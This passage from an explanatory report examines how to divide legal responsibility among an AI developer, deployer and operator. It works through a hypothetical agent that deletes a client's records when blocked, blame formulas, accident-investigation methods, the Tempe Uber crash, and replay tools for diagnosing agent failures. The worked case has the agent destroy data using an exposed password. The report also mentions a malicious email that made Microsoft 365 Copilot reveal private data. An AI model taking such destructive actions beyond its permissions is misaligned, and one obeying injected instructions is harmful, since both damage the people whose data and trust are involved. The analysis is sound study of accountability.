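- rationality: no group receives more blame than the amount it could have saved by changing only its own conduct;
- performance monotonicity: an agent never receives more blame for switching to a policy that performs better, while the others' policies stay the same.

The rules studied in the paper give very different results for the worked accident. The marginal contribution rule is the but-for test, since it assigns each party the loss that party could have prevented alone. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but gives equal weight to every combination of the other parties instead of every order. Average participation, the paper's own proposal, takes the loss each possible group could have prevented and divides it equally among the group's relevant members. It then averages each party's shares over all the groups.

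| Rule | Version A (developer, deployer, operator) | Total | Version B (developer, deployer, operator) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 100%, 100%, 100% | 300% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100% |
| Shapley value | 33%, 33%, 33% | 100% | 67%, 17%, 17% | 100% |
| Banzhaf index | 25%, 25%, 25% | 75% | 75%, 25%, 25% | 125% |
| Average participation | 33%, 33%, 33% | 100% | 33%, 19%, 19% | 71% |

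Marginal contribution and the Banzhaf index can both assign more total blame than there is damage. The Shapley value violates the rationality condition in version B, because it blames the deployer and the operator even though neither could have prevented any of the damage alone.

Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no rule can combine efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity. The Shapley value has the first three, so it must sometimes assign a party more blame after that party improves. Suppose a flawed model costs a client firm $100,000 a year in deleted data. The deployer can add a slow check that stops every deletion but costs the firm $60,000 a year in delays. A sound model without the check would cost the firm nothing. Without the check, the Shapley value assigns $80,000 of the loss to the developer and $20,000 to the deployer. With the check, the total loss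 falls to $60,000 and each party's share is $30,000, so the deployer is blamed for $10,000 more even though it saved the firm $40,000 a year.

This happens because one of the two orders starts by fixing the model. Once the model is sound, the check is wasted, and that order assigns the whole $60,000 to the deployer. Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation in which one agent could override another's mistakes but incurred a penalty for doing so. The overriding agent performed best when it had a correct picture of its partner, but the Shapley value did not give it the least blame in that case.

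Average participation gives up efficiency to satisfy a weaker form of performance monotonicity. Shares that total only 71% may not matter when blaming software, but in a lawsuit over version B they would leave the blameless owner of the records with about $286,000 of the loss.

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that courts don't expect defendants to be perfect. If adding the check was reasonable, given the models on sale, the deployer did nothing wrong and owes nothing. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds, in an economic model of liability, that both the NESS test and the Shapley value give all parties the best incentives, essentially because they guarantee full compensation. The paper prefers the Shapley value, partly for its axioms and partly because it can reflect the size of the loss.

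Triantafyllou and colleagues also consider cases where investigators are unsure how the agents behaved. "Blackstone consistency" requires that uncertainty never increase anyone's blame, and is named after the English jurist's view that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to punish one innocent person. One way to meet this requirement is to give each agent the lowest blame compatible with the evidence. If the same rule were applied to the storage system and nobody could establish whether version A or version B was true, the developer would bear 1/3 of the loss and the others 1/6 each, leaving 1/3 unassigned.

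This work judged agents on their average performance, whereas a lawsuit concerns one event. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) attributes responsibility for a specific event in a sequence of decisions, including when each agent sees only part of the situation. It does this by connecting models of multi-agent decisions to structural causal models.

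### A graph with weights based on judgement

The causal graph in *Operational Agency* accounts for fault from the start. Mukherjee and Chang draw a node for each person, company and AI agent involved, and an arrow for each way one influenced another. Each arrow has a description, such as "control prompt", and a weight, which is Heavy, Moderate or Light in their examples, though they would also accept a numerical scale.

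A judge or jury, rather than a formula, would set these weights after considering the system's goals, its ability to predict the harm, and its safeguards. In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material. The developer gave legal compliance a low priority and ignored its own test results, so its arrow is Heavy. The user's arrow is Light if the request was innocent, and Heavy if the user told the agent to get around access restrictions. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that one internal email about a risk might justify a Moderate weight, while a pattern of warnings that managers ignored for commercial reasons might justify a Heavy one.

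In the worked accident, the developer's test results and the warning the operator ignored could each justify a Heavy weight, and the deployer's missing confirmation step might justify a Moderate one. Mukherjee and Chang give no rule for converting these weights into percentages. If Heavy counts as 3 and Moderate as 2, the developer and the operator each bear 37.5% of the responsibility and the deployer bears 25%. If Heavy counts as 5 instead, the deployer's share falls to about 17%.

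The weights would also be the same in versions A and B, because the framework covers culpability and leaves factual causation to other rules. It is therefore useful for organising evidence for a jury, as its inventors intend, but it does not make the jury's hardest step any easier.

### How the description changes the result

Even with a formula that everyone accepts, someone has to decide what counts as normal conduct. Ferey and Dehez start from the normal course of events, in which nobody acts wrongfully and the damage is zero. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a more refined definition of causation that accounts for what is normal or typical, because this affects what people regard as a cause.

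Suppose a court decides that a careful deployer did not need to add a confirmation step. The missing step is then treated as a given circumstance, not as the deployer's failure. In version A, the developer and the operator now bear $500,000 each. In version B, the developer's flaw is now enough by itself to destroy the records, so the developer bears the full $1,000,000. The operator's share drops from $166,667 to nothing, although its conduct and the standard for judging it have not changed.

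The defence of the formulas is that they can use the baseline negligence law already supplies, the conduct of a reasonably careful party. This works well where that standard is clear. For AI agents the standard is still unsettled, so the choice of baseline may matter more than the choice of formula.

Results also depend on which factors the model includes. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If the model contains only the two throws and the broken bottle, both children have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree falls to 0, and Suzy's is either 1 or 1/2, depending on which hypothetical situations one allows.

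A small change to version B has the same effect. Suppose the storage system checks the agent's own delete rights first, and checks the password only if the agent lacks them. The agent had the rights, so the system never used the password. In a model that includes this detail, the operator's degree of responsibility is 0. The operator's Shapley share, calculated from the losses alone, is still $166,667. Chockler and Halpern expect a court to hold Billy partly responsible, but a court that applied the ordinary rules of causation might well excuse an operator whose password played no part in the deletion. Either way, reaching an answer requires logs detailed enough to show which permission the system used.

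Leaving out a party can matter even more. In October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi misread the collision, tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Mukherjee and Chang name two key nodes, Cruise and its driving system. These nodes suit a claim about the dragging, but a graph meant to divide responsibility for all her injuries would also need a node for the driver who hit her first.

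Including an irrelevant party by mistake doesn't change the other parties' Shapley values. Ferey and Dehez give the example of a man who was speeding on a distant motorway when three other people pushed a car off a mountain. He never makes a difference to the damage, so he pays nothing and the others pay the same as they would without him. Adding a relevant party does change the shares. If the cloud provider in version A had also been careless by deleting records without a delay that would have saved them, each of the four parties would bear 1/4.

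How one counts the parties affects their shares for the same reason. Suppose the deployer in version A is two firms, one that gave the agent its delete rights and another that left out the confirmation step. If the harm required both failures, there are now four necessary failures, and each party's Shapley share is 1/4. The two deploying firms together bear 1/2, or $500,000, where a single deployer would have borne $333,333. The developer and the operator each pay $83,333 less because deployment was divided between two other firms.

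In version B, splitting the deployer into two firms leaves their joint share at 1/6, but raises the operator's share from 1/6 to 1/4 and lowers the developer's from 2/3 to 7/12. The degrees of responsibility don't change in either version because they don't have to add up to a fixed total. For the same reason, a court can't use them to divide damages.

Weights can partly fix this. If each of the two firms in version A has half the weight of the developer or the operator, the weighted Shapley value brings their joint share back to 1/3. But someone must first decide that the two firms should count as one party. The worked accident already depends on such a decision, since it counts the careless employee and the client firm as one operator. If the firm had also carelessly failed to supervise the employee, and supervision would have prevented the loss, counting the two separately would raise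 their joint share from 1/3 to 1/2.

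## What accident investigators look for, and why they assign no shares

Any formula for dividing responsibility needs an accurate description of the accident. Transport accident investigators have a lot of practice at producing such descriptions, but they don't divide responsibility.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international standard for investigating aircraft accidents. Its paragraph 3.1, reproduced in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), makes preventing accidents the "sole objective" of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability. The *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), published by ICAO, the United Nations agency behind the annex, repeats the rule and adds that any proceedings to apportion blame must be separate from the investigation.

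Investigators assign no shares of responsibility partly because this helps them get evidence. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety* argues that this rule, together with their independence, lets investigators review crucial material and reach conclusions about the cause. A pilot or an engineer who expects to be sued has good reason to say as little as possible.

Investigators can also recommend changes to parties who were not at fault. In version A of the worked accident, the cheapest way to prevent another loss might be for the storage company to delay every deletion by a day. If the company had done nothing wrong, a court could not make it pay just because it had been in a good position to help.

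### Keeping the conclusions out of civil suits

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents in aviation and other kinds of transport. It determines a "probable cause" for each accident, often lists contributing factors, and recommends changes, but it does not assign percentages of responsibility.

The U.S. Code prohibits using any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages over that accident. The ban covers the report that contains the agency's determinations, including the probable cause, according to eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*. Litigants may use the investigators' factual report, which is a separate document.

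It can be hard to separate an investigation's facts from its conclusions about cause. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech.*, a helicopter case in which one side argued that factual information from an investigation is admissible. The court struck out the NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. An expert can safely start from recorded speeds and times, but has to reach an independent conclusion about what caused the accident.

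The ban applies only to civil suits for damages, so prosecutors, journalists and the public can still treat a probable cause as a verdict.

### Four methods applied to version A

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with the event to be prevented and works backwards through its possible causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. The tree shows the smallest combinations of failures that produce the event, called "minimal cut sets". If the analyst knows how often each failure occurs, they can also use the tree to calculate the probability of the event.

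Version A has one AND gate with the three parties' failures beneath it. Suppose again that 10% of developers, 50% of deployers and 20% of operators are careless, all independently. The three failures then coincide in 1% of cases, and halving any of these rates halves the risk. Version B has two minimal cut sets and a risk of 6%. Halving the developers' rate would reduce the risk to 3%, halving the deployers' rate to 4%, and halving the operators' rate to 5.5%. These reductions can help a regulator choose precautions but, like the earlier figures for preventable accidents, they can't serve as shares of the damages.

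Why-Because Analysis, which Peter Ladkin and colleagues developed at Bielefeld University in the 1990s, is a method for explaining past accidents. The analyst lists the events and conditions that the evidence establishes, applies the but-for test to them in pairs, and draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. The analyst then checks whether the causes listed for each event were together enough to produce it, and looks for a missing cause if they were not.

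In version A, the agent's command, the missing confirmation step and the readable password would each have an arrow leading to the deletion. These causes are not enough, because the records would have been safe if the storage system had refused all such commands. So the graph also includes the system's acceptance of the command, although that was nobody's fault. Further back, the graph would include the obstacle that blocked the agent's task and the developer's decision to release the model. In version B, the method has the same trouble with the deployer and the operator as the but-for test does.

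Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, thought many accidents begin with ordinary decisions made far from the scene by people under pressure to save time or money. An analyst using his method, AcciMap, needs evidence about these decisions as well as the accident itself. The analyst arranges the causes on a diagram, with equipment and physical events at the bottom, then the people at the scene, their managers, the company, regulators, and government at the top. Arrows show how decisions at one level affected the others.

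For version A, the deletion would be near the bottom, with the employee's decision to ignore the warning just above it. The analyst would then look for reasons higher up. Perhaps the client firm had nobody in charge of passwords, the deployer left out the confirmation step because customers found it annoying, and the developer had a release date to meet. If no law or industry standard required confirmation before a deletion, that would appear at the top.

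Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed a different model of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. People, companies and software each control something by giving instructions and receiving feedback. An accident happens when these controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, which can occur even if every component works as designed. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the procedure for applying the model to a particular accident. The analyst identifies the hazard and the safety rule that should have contained it, then draws a diagram of who controlled what. For each controller, the analyst establishes what it was supposed to do, what it did, what assumptions it acted on and why its actions seemed sensible at the time. The analysis produces a list of weaknesses in the whole control structure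 and recommendations for fixing them.

The rule that failed in version A might be that no agent may permanently delete data without a person's approval. The developer may have assumed that deployers would add a confirmation step, while the deployer assumed that the model would request approval first. The employee may have thought of the exposed password as a risk from hackers, not from the firm's own agent. A CAST analyst would ask whether the developer's test results ever reached the deployer. If they did not, the most useful recommendation might be to create a reporting channel between the two companies, since the lack of one is hard to describe as either company's failure alone.

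### When investigators disagree about the cause

EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic in 1999, killing all 217 people on board. The NTSB concluded that the relief first officer's control inputs caused the crash, but did not determine why he made them. The Egyptian authorities, who had the same flight recorder data, rejected this conclusion and considered a mechanical fault a plausible explanation.

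Investigators can also agree on the events but disagree about which to call the cause. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that would have helped. A presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", but it also described systemic problems. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that such a complex and tightly connected system was bound to fail eventually. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, points out that the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout.

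Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012) compared AcciMap, STAMP and a third method, HFACS, by applying them to an accident in which six students and their teacher drowned in a New Zealand gorge. The results differed considerably. Underwood and Waterson (2014) found more agreement when they applied AcciMap, STAMP and an Australian investigation model to the 2007 derailment at Grayrigg in England. All three covered the wider system, though they presented it differently.

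Analysts who use the same method can also disagree. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested a version of HFACS, which sorts the causes of incidents into standard categories, at an Australian Defence Force air traffic control unit. Agreement between analysts was low even on the broad categories, and individual analysts were inconsistent over several months.

These results are about as discouraging as the research on jurors' percentages. But a disagreement over a causal graph is easier to examine, because it is about particular arrows that evidence may support or refute. The two juries imagined earlier, by contrast, reached different percentages from identical facts.

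### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no pedestrian crossing. A Volvo SUV hit and killed her. Uber had fitted the car with its own experimental driving system and was testing it on public roads, so the company was both developer and operator. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver employed by Uber, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

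The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's automated driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
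| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of where the pedestrian had been and treated her as a new object, so it failed to detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Its design also didn't allow for pedestrians who intended to cross anywhere other than at a crossing. Uber knew that people did this, because its safety drivers often met them and trained for it with motorised dummies.

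The system planned to steer around Herzberg 1.5 seconds before the impact, but 0.3 seconds later it determined that this was no longer possible. Uber had programmed it to then hold back from emergency braking for one second, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The system gave Vasquez no alert during that second. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so 0.2 seconds before the impact the system sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

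The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed its sensors would work perfectly, but a test-track reconstruction by the British firm Thatcham Research also found that the standard car would have avoided the collision or slowed considerably.

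Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to the NTSB, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

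Her lawyers, however, said she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023). She had told the NTSB that the company phone was on the passenger seat and that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no activity at that time.

Uber's management had made such inattention more likely. Until the autumn of 2017 the company put two people in each test car, but then it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Even so, Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine. It had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB cites research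 showing that people become worse at monitoring an automated system when it seldom fails. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the agency had asked six manufacturers to find better ways of checking that drivers were paying attention.

### What the NTSB called the cause

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency, which all resulted from an inadequate safety culture. They also included Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

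The evidence doesn't establish that Vasquez's inattention was more of a cause than Uber's decisions, though this wording suggests it was. Her attention would probably have prevented the death, and so would Volvo's emergency braking. If both judgements are right, the two failures were equally necessary, as in version A. Putting one of them first therefore needs a reason other than necessity, such as its closeness in time to the crash or how badly Vasquez broke her instructions.

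An analysis on the website Visual Expert argues that the NTSB's conclusion contradicts its own account of how poorly people supervise automated cars. The argument has some merit, because the agency itself described Vasquez's prolonged distraction as a "typical effect" of complacency. If most people in a job will eventually stop paying attention, the design of the job explains the lapse better than the character of the person doing it. But Vasquez had also put the phone in place before the trip began, and she knew the company prohibited using it.

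The NTSB's six recommendations give a different impression from its probable cause. Two went to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities and one to Uber. None asked safety drivers to try harder. The city of Tempe had also replaced a decorative brick path on the central reservation with rocks, though no recommendation required it. The path had looked like a walkway to the road, despite signs telling pedestrians not to cross there. Investigators could not determine how Herzberg had reached the central reservation, so nobody knows whether the path played any part in her death.

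### What the prosecutors did

The Maricopa County prosecutors passed the case to Yavapai County because they had once worked with Uber on a safety campaign. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no further explanation, according to Jones Day (2019). She recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further, Fortune (2019) reported. The NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture more than eight months later.

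Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried up to eight years in prison, according to *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber’s self-driving car* (newmobility.news, 2023). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

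The endangerment conviction does not establish that Vasquez caused Herzberg's death. Endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of death or injury, whether or not any harm follows, so the court could accept the plea without deciding causation.

Criminal law also does not divide fault into shares. Each defendant is guilty or not, and convicting one does not reduce the guilt of another. Prosecutors would have needed proof beyond reasonable doubt and an offence that fitted Uber's conduct, whereas the NTSB could criticise a poor safety culture that broke no criminal law. So the decision not to charge Uber is consistent with the NTSB's findings, though nobody can tell whether it was a good decision without published reasons.

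Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the Tempe crash, so no jury assigned percentages of fault, as one later did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Under vicarious liability, a civil court could have made Uber pay for Vasquez's carelessness as well as its own, because it employed her. How fault was divided between them would then have mattered little to the family, but in the criminal case Vasquez faced the consequences alone.

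### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they only partly controlled. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it by leaving the blame with the nearest human operator.

Her main aviation example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the automation handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The angle then became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to lower the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning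 returned. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The machine indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so its operators could not have known anything was wrong. The public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiries, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are more likely when an accident gets immediate publicity and the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it.

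The Tempe crash meets both conditions. Soon after it, before investigators published anything about the software, the city's police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. The concept also fits the way the system handed over control. Uber relied on Vasquez to handle any emergency the software could not, yet the software raised no alarm until a fifth of a second before the impact, too late for any human to do anything useful.

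The concept fits less well in other respects. The Air France pilots were struggling with misleading instruments, but Vasquez had a clear view of Herzberg and enough time to brake. She also had full control over whether a television show was playing. Elish's definition requires responsibility to be misattributed, but Vasquez really was partly responsible. The technology didn't escape blame either, since the NTSB criticised it at length and Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests.

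The better conclusion is that Vasquez was partly responsible, but the criminal case concentrated responsibility on her. Part of the evidence is that Uber caught 18 other drivers using phones even though it seldom checked. A useful test for future cases is whether another reasonably careful person in the same position would probably have failed too. In version A, such a person would probably have heeded the specific warning about the password that the employee ignored. They would be much more likely to ignore it if they received 200 such warnings a day, almost all of them trivial.

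### What courts could borrow

A court could ask the parties to agree on a causal graph before anyone argued about percentages of fault. Each arrow in the graph would need evidence, and the jury would decide only the disputed arrows. Jurors would still have to compare the parties' fault, but they would do so from the same version of events.

Simulating what would have happened without each failure could also help. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. In version A, an expert could run the agent repeatedly on a copy of the storage system, with and without the confirmation step, though reconstructing an AI agent's decisions raises difficulties of its own.

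AcciMap would make it harder to overlook a responsible party. Leaving one out distorts the results of the Shapley value and similar formulas. The search has no natural end, though. Investigators can list a regulator's inaction as a factor and recommend a new rule. But if a court assigned the regulator a share of the fault, the victim might be unable to collect that share if the law protects the regulator from being sued.

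The probable cause is the part that courts should not borrow. Investigators choose it from several necessary factors without a stated method, and people readily mistake it for a ranking. Newsday's report on Vasquez's plea, for example, describes her inattention as the "main cause" according to the NTSB, but the agency did not use that term.

If investigators also had to assign blame, they would probably lose much of their evidence. Uber gave the NTSB detailed records of the trip. It also told the agency that supervisors seldom checked the recordings of drivers and that the company's revised software would have prevented the crash. Volvo and Arizona's transport department also took part in the investigation. Companies would be far less willing to share such information with an agency that would then set their share of the damages. Investigators might also spend less time on causes for which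 nobody could be made to pay, such as a missing reporting channel or a badly chosen radio frequency.

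## Reconstructing what an AI agent did and which party's choice mattered

Each party's mistake is known in the worked accident, but in a real case the company that lost its records might know only that they were gone. To win a claim against any of the three parties, it would have to trace the delete command back to a choice that party made. This kind of analysis is still at an early stage for AI incidents, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

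### The evidence and who holds it

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors stay the same wherever the agent works, and include the training data, the training methods, the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are specific to the job, such as an unclear task, too much access or misleading information. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handled the job, such as missing or misunderstanding something, choosing a bad course of action or carrying out a good one badly. The term "cognitive" describes behaviour and does not assume that the agent has a humanlike mind.

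The cognitive error is closest to the harm, but it arises from the other two kinds of factor, so an investigator works backwards from it. In version A, the agent's tendency to delete data when blocked is a system factor that traces back to the developer. The delete rights and the readable password are contextual factors that trace back to the deployer and the operator. System factors don't always trace back to the developer, because a deployer often writes the system prompt and the scaffolding.

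| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it could show in version A |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, change history and test results | Developer | Whether the developer knew that the model deleted data |
| System prompt and scaffolding | Deployer | Whether the deployer told the agent to ask first |
| Permissions and confirmation settings | Deployer and operator | Who gave the agent its delete rights |
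| The employee's instructions, warnings and approvals | Operator, often the deployer too | Whether the employee saw the password warning |
| The model's inputs, written reasoning and tool calls | Deployer, and the developer if it hosts the model | What blocked the agent and what it did next |
| Access log of the storage system | Storage company | Which permissions the command carried |

The owner of the records holds none of this, because it gave its data to the client firm and had no dealings with the developer or the deployer. Once it sues, a court can order the parties to produce their records, but only those that still exist. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for nothing to be stored. An owner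 that noticed the deletion after six weeks might find the developer's copy gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an agent has risky permissions. Legal duties to keep such records are only beginning to appear.

Without the logs, outsiders often can't explain why an incident happened, even when they can describe it. In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Public information does not show whether the model mistook the email's hidden commands for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Mistaking them would suggest a failure to separate trusted from untrusted text, while knowingly complying would suggest a failure in how the model was trained to respond.

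### Rerunning the incident

To find out which choice mattered, an investigator can restore the files, permissions and conversation to their state just before a chosen step, change one factor and let the same agent continue. Researchers call this counterfactual replay.

One rerun proves little, because a language model's output is partly random. Canale and Soulis (2026) measured the effect of this randomness in *ReplayRCA*, using agents that did simulated office work for an online shop. When they restarted failed runs at random steps and changed nothing, 27.7% of the reruns succeeded. They therefore compare every correction with a placebo, in which the agent's original action goes through the same restart. If a correction succeeds in four out of five reruns and the placebo in one out of five, they credit the correction with a 60-percentage-point improvement.

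*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) takes a similar approach, resampling one step many times and measuring how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. When several steps interact, it estimates a Shapley value for each. The researchers tested the method on artificial failures whose causes they knew.

A court wants to know whether a corrected model would have avoided the particular deletion in dispute, which a change in probability does not directly show. Suppose an expert reruns version A 100 times with the flawed model and 100 times with a corrected one. The flawed model sends the delete command in 30 runs and the corrected model in 20, so the flaw raised the risk by 10 percentage points. At most 20 of the 30 deletions would have happened anyway, so the correction would have prevented at least 10 of them, or a third. But it might have prevented all 30, if the corrected model's deletions would have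 come in other runs. The probability that the flaw was a but-for cause is therefore between 33% and 100%. Further reruns would measure the two rates more precisely but wouldn't narrow this range.

If the corrected model deleted data in only 3 runs, the range would be 90% to 100%. A claimant who must show that something is more likely than not would then succeed.

The operator's failure is easier to test. Without the password, version A's storage system refuses the command every time, although the agent might then look for another way in. Rerunning the software cannot establish the effect of the confirmation step, because that depends on whether a person would have read the request and refused it.

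The expert also needs the original model. The developer may have replaced it by the time of the trial, and a rerun on its successor tests a different product. Ezell and colleagues therefore want incident reports to give the exact model version and settings such as the random seed, which fixes the model's random choices. The agent's surroundings change too. Canale and Soulis could check that their simulated shop reproduced every original response exactly, but it is usually impossible to return a live website or a shared storage system to its earlier state.

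### Finding the failed step automatically

The failed runs in *ReplayRCA* averaged 66 steps, and people are slow at reading logs that long, so researchers have tried to automate the search for what went wrong. The Who&When dataset, released in 2025, set the standard task, which is to identify the agent responsible and the decisive step from the log of a failure by a team of AI agents. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy on both parts of the dataset. The previous leading method had found the right step in 29% of failures by hand-designed teams and 52% of failures by automatically generated ones. Finding the right agent remains much easier than finding the right step.

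Who&When records the agents' outputs but not their inputs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that this omission makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of Who&When's 184 cases. They collected 220 new failures with complete records from three agent systems, and tested how much worse an AI investigator performs when parts of those records are missing.

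| What the investigator has | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Complete record and the ability to rerun the task | 66.7% | 33.3% |

A claimant who sees only what an agent did is in the situation shown in the first row. The developer and the deployer hold the inputs, so they can investigate far more effectively, but they also have a reason to blame someone else.

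Even the answers counted as correct depend on a choice about responsibility. If one agent makes a mistake and another has the job of checking for it, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the checker that missed it. This rule resembles the old "last clear chance" doctrine. In version A, it would shift attention from the model to whoever had the job of approving deletions, but the deployer had given nobody that job. The human experts who labelled the failures also disagreed at first, with agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

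*Who&When Pro* avoids disputed labels by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error, which produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. But each of those runs failed because of one inserted error, whereas the deletion in version A required three separate failures.

*ReplayRCA* uses no labels and instead tests whether a diagnosis works. Thirteen AI models each read the complete logs of 62 recurring failures and proposed one replacement action per failure. The best score, by Grok 4.7, was 51.3 percentage points above the placebo, but no difference between any two models was statistically reliable. For five of the failures, no model proposed an action that worked. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time, so a court should be wary of any single diagnosis. Canale and Soulis also acknowledge that a replacement action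 can make a run succeed without correcting the original cause of the failure.

These tools could save an investigator a lot of reading, but they identify a component or a step, while the legal dispute is about which companies are responsible. In version A, almost any method would pick out the delete command, which all three parties helped make possible.

### A proposal for responsibility records

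*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls for companies to create the evidence before anything goes wrong. They would keep a continuous record, called "explicit provenance", of which party supplied each component, how the components depend on one another and what each one did. Every party would also write down its obligations to the others before deployment. In the example accident, these written obligations might have exposed the developer's and the deployer's mistaken assumptions about each other before any harm occurred.

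The records would be used to calculate each party's share of responsibility, with all shares adding up to 1. A party's causal contribution is the probability of the harm as events unfolded, minus what that probability would have been if the party's relevant decisions had been neutralised. A party that could not reasonably have foreseen the harm gets a share of zero, and the others get shares in proportion to their contributions. The remainder goes to institutions, such as regulators or standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but did not.

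In version A, each party's contribution is 1 and each could have foreseen the harm, so the three shares are equal. But the formula doesn't determine how large the shares are. Each party could bear a third, leaving institutions none, or 20%, leaving institutions 40%. If nobody could collect from a regulator, the second split would leave the owner of the records $400,000 short. In version B, the developer's contribution is 1 and the others' are 0, so the deployer and the operator escape responsibility, as they do under the but-for test.

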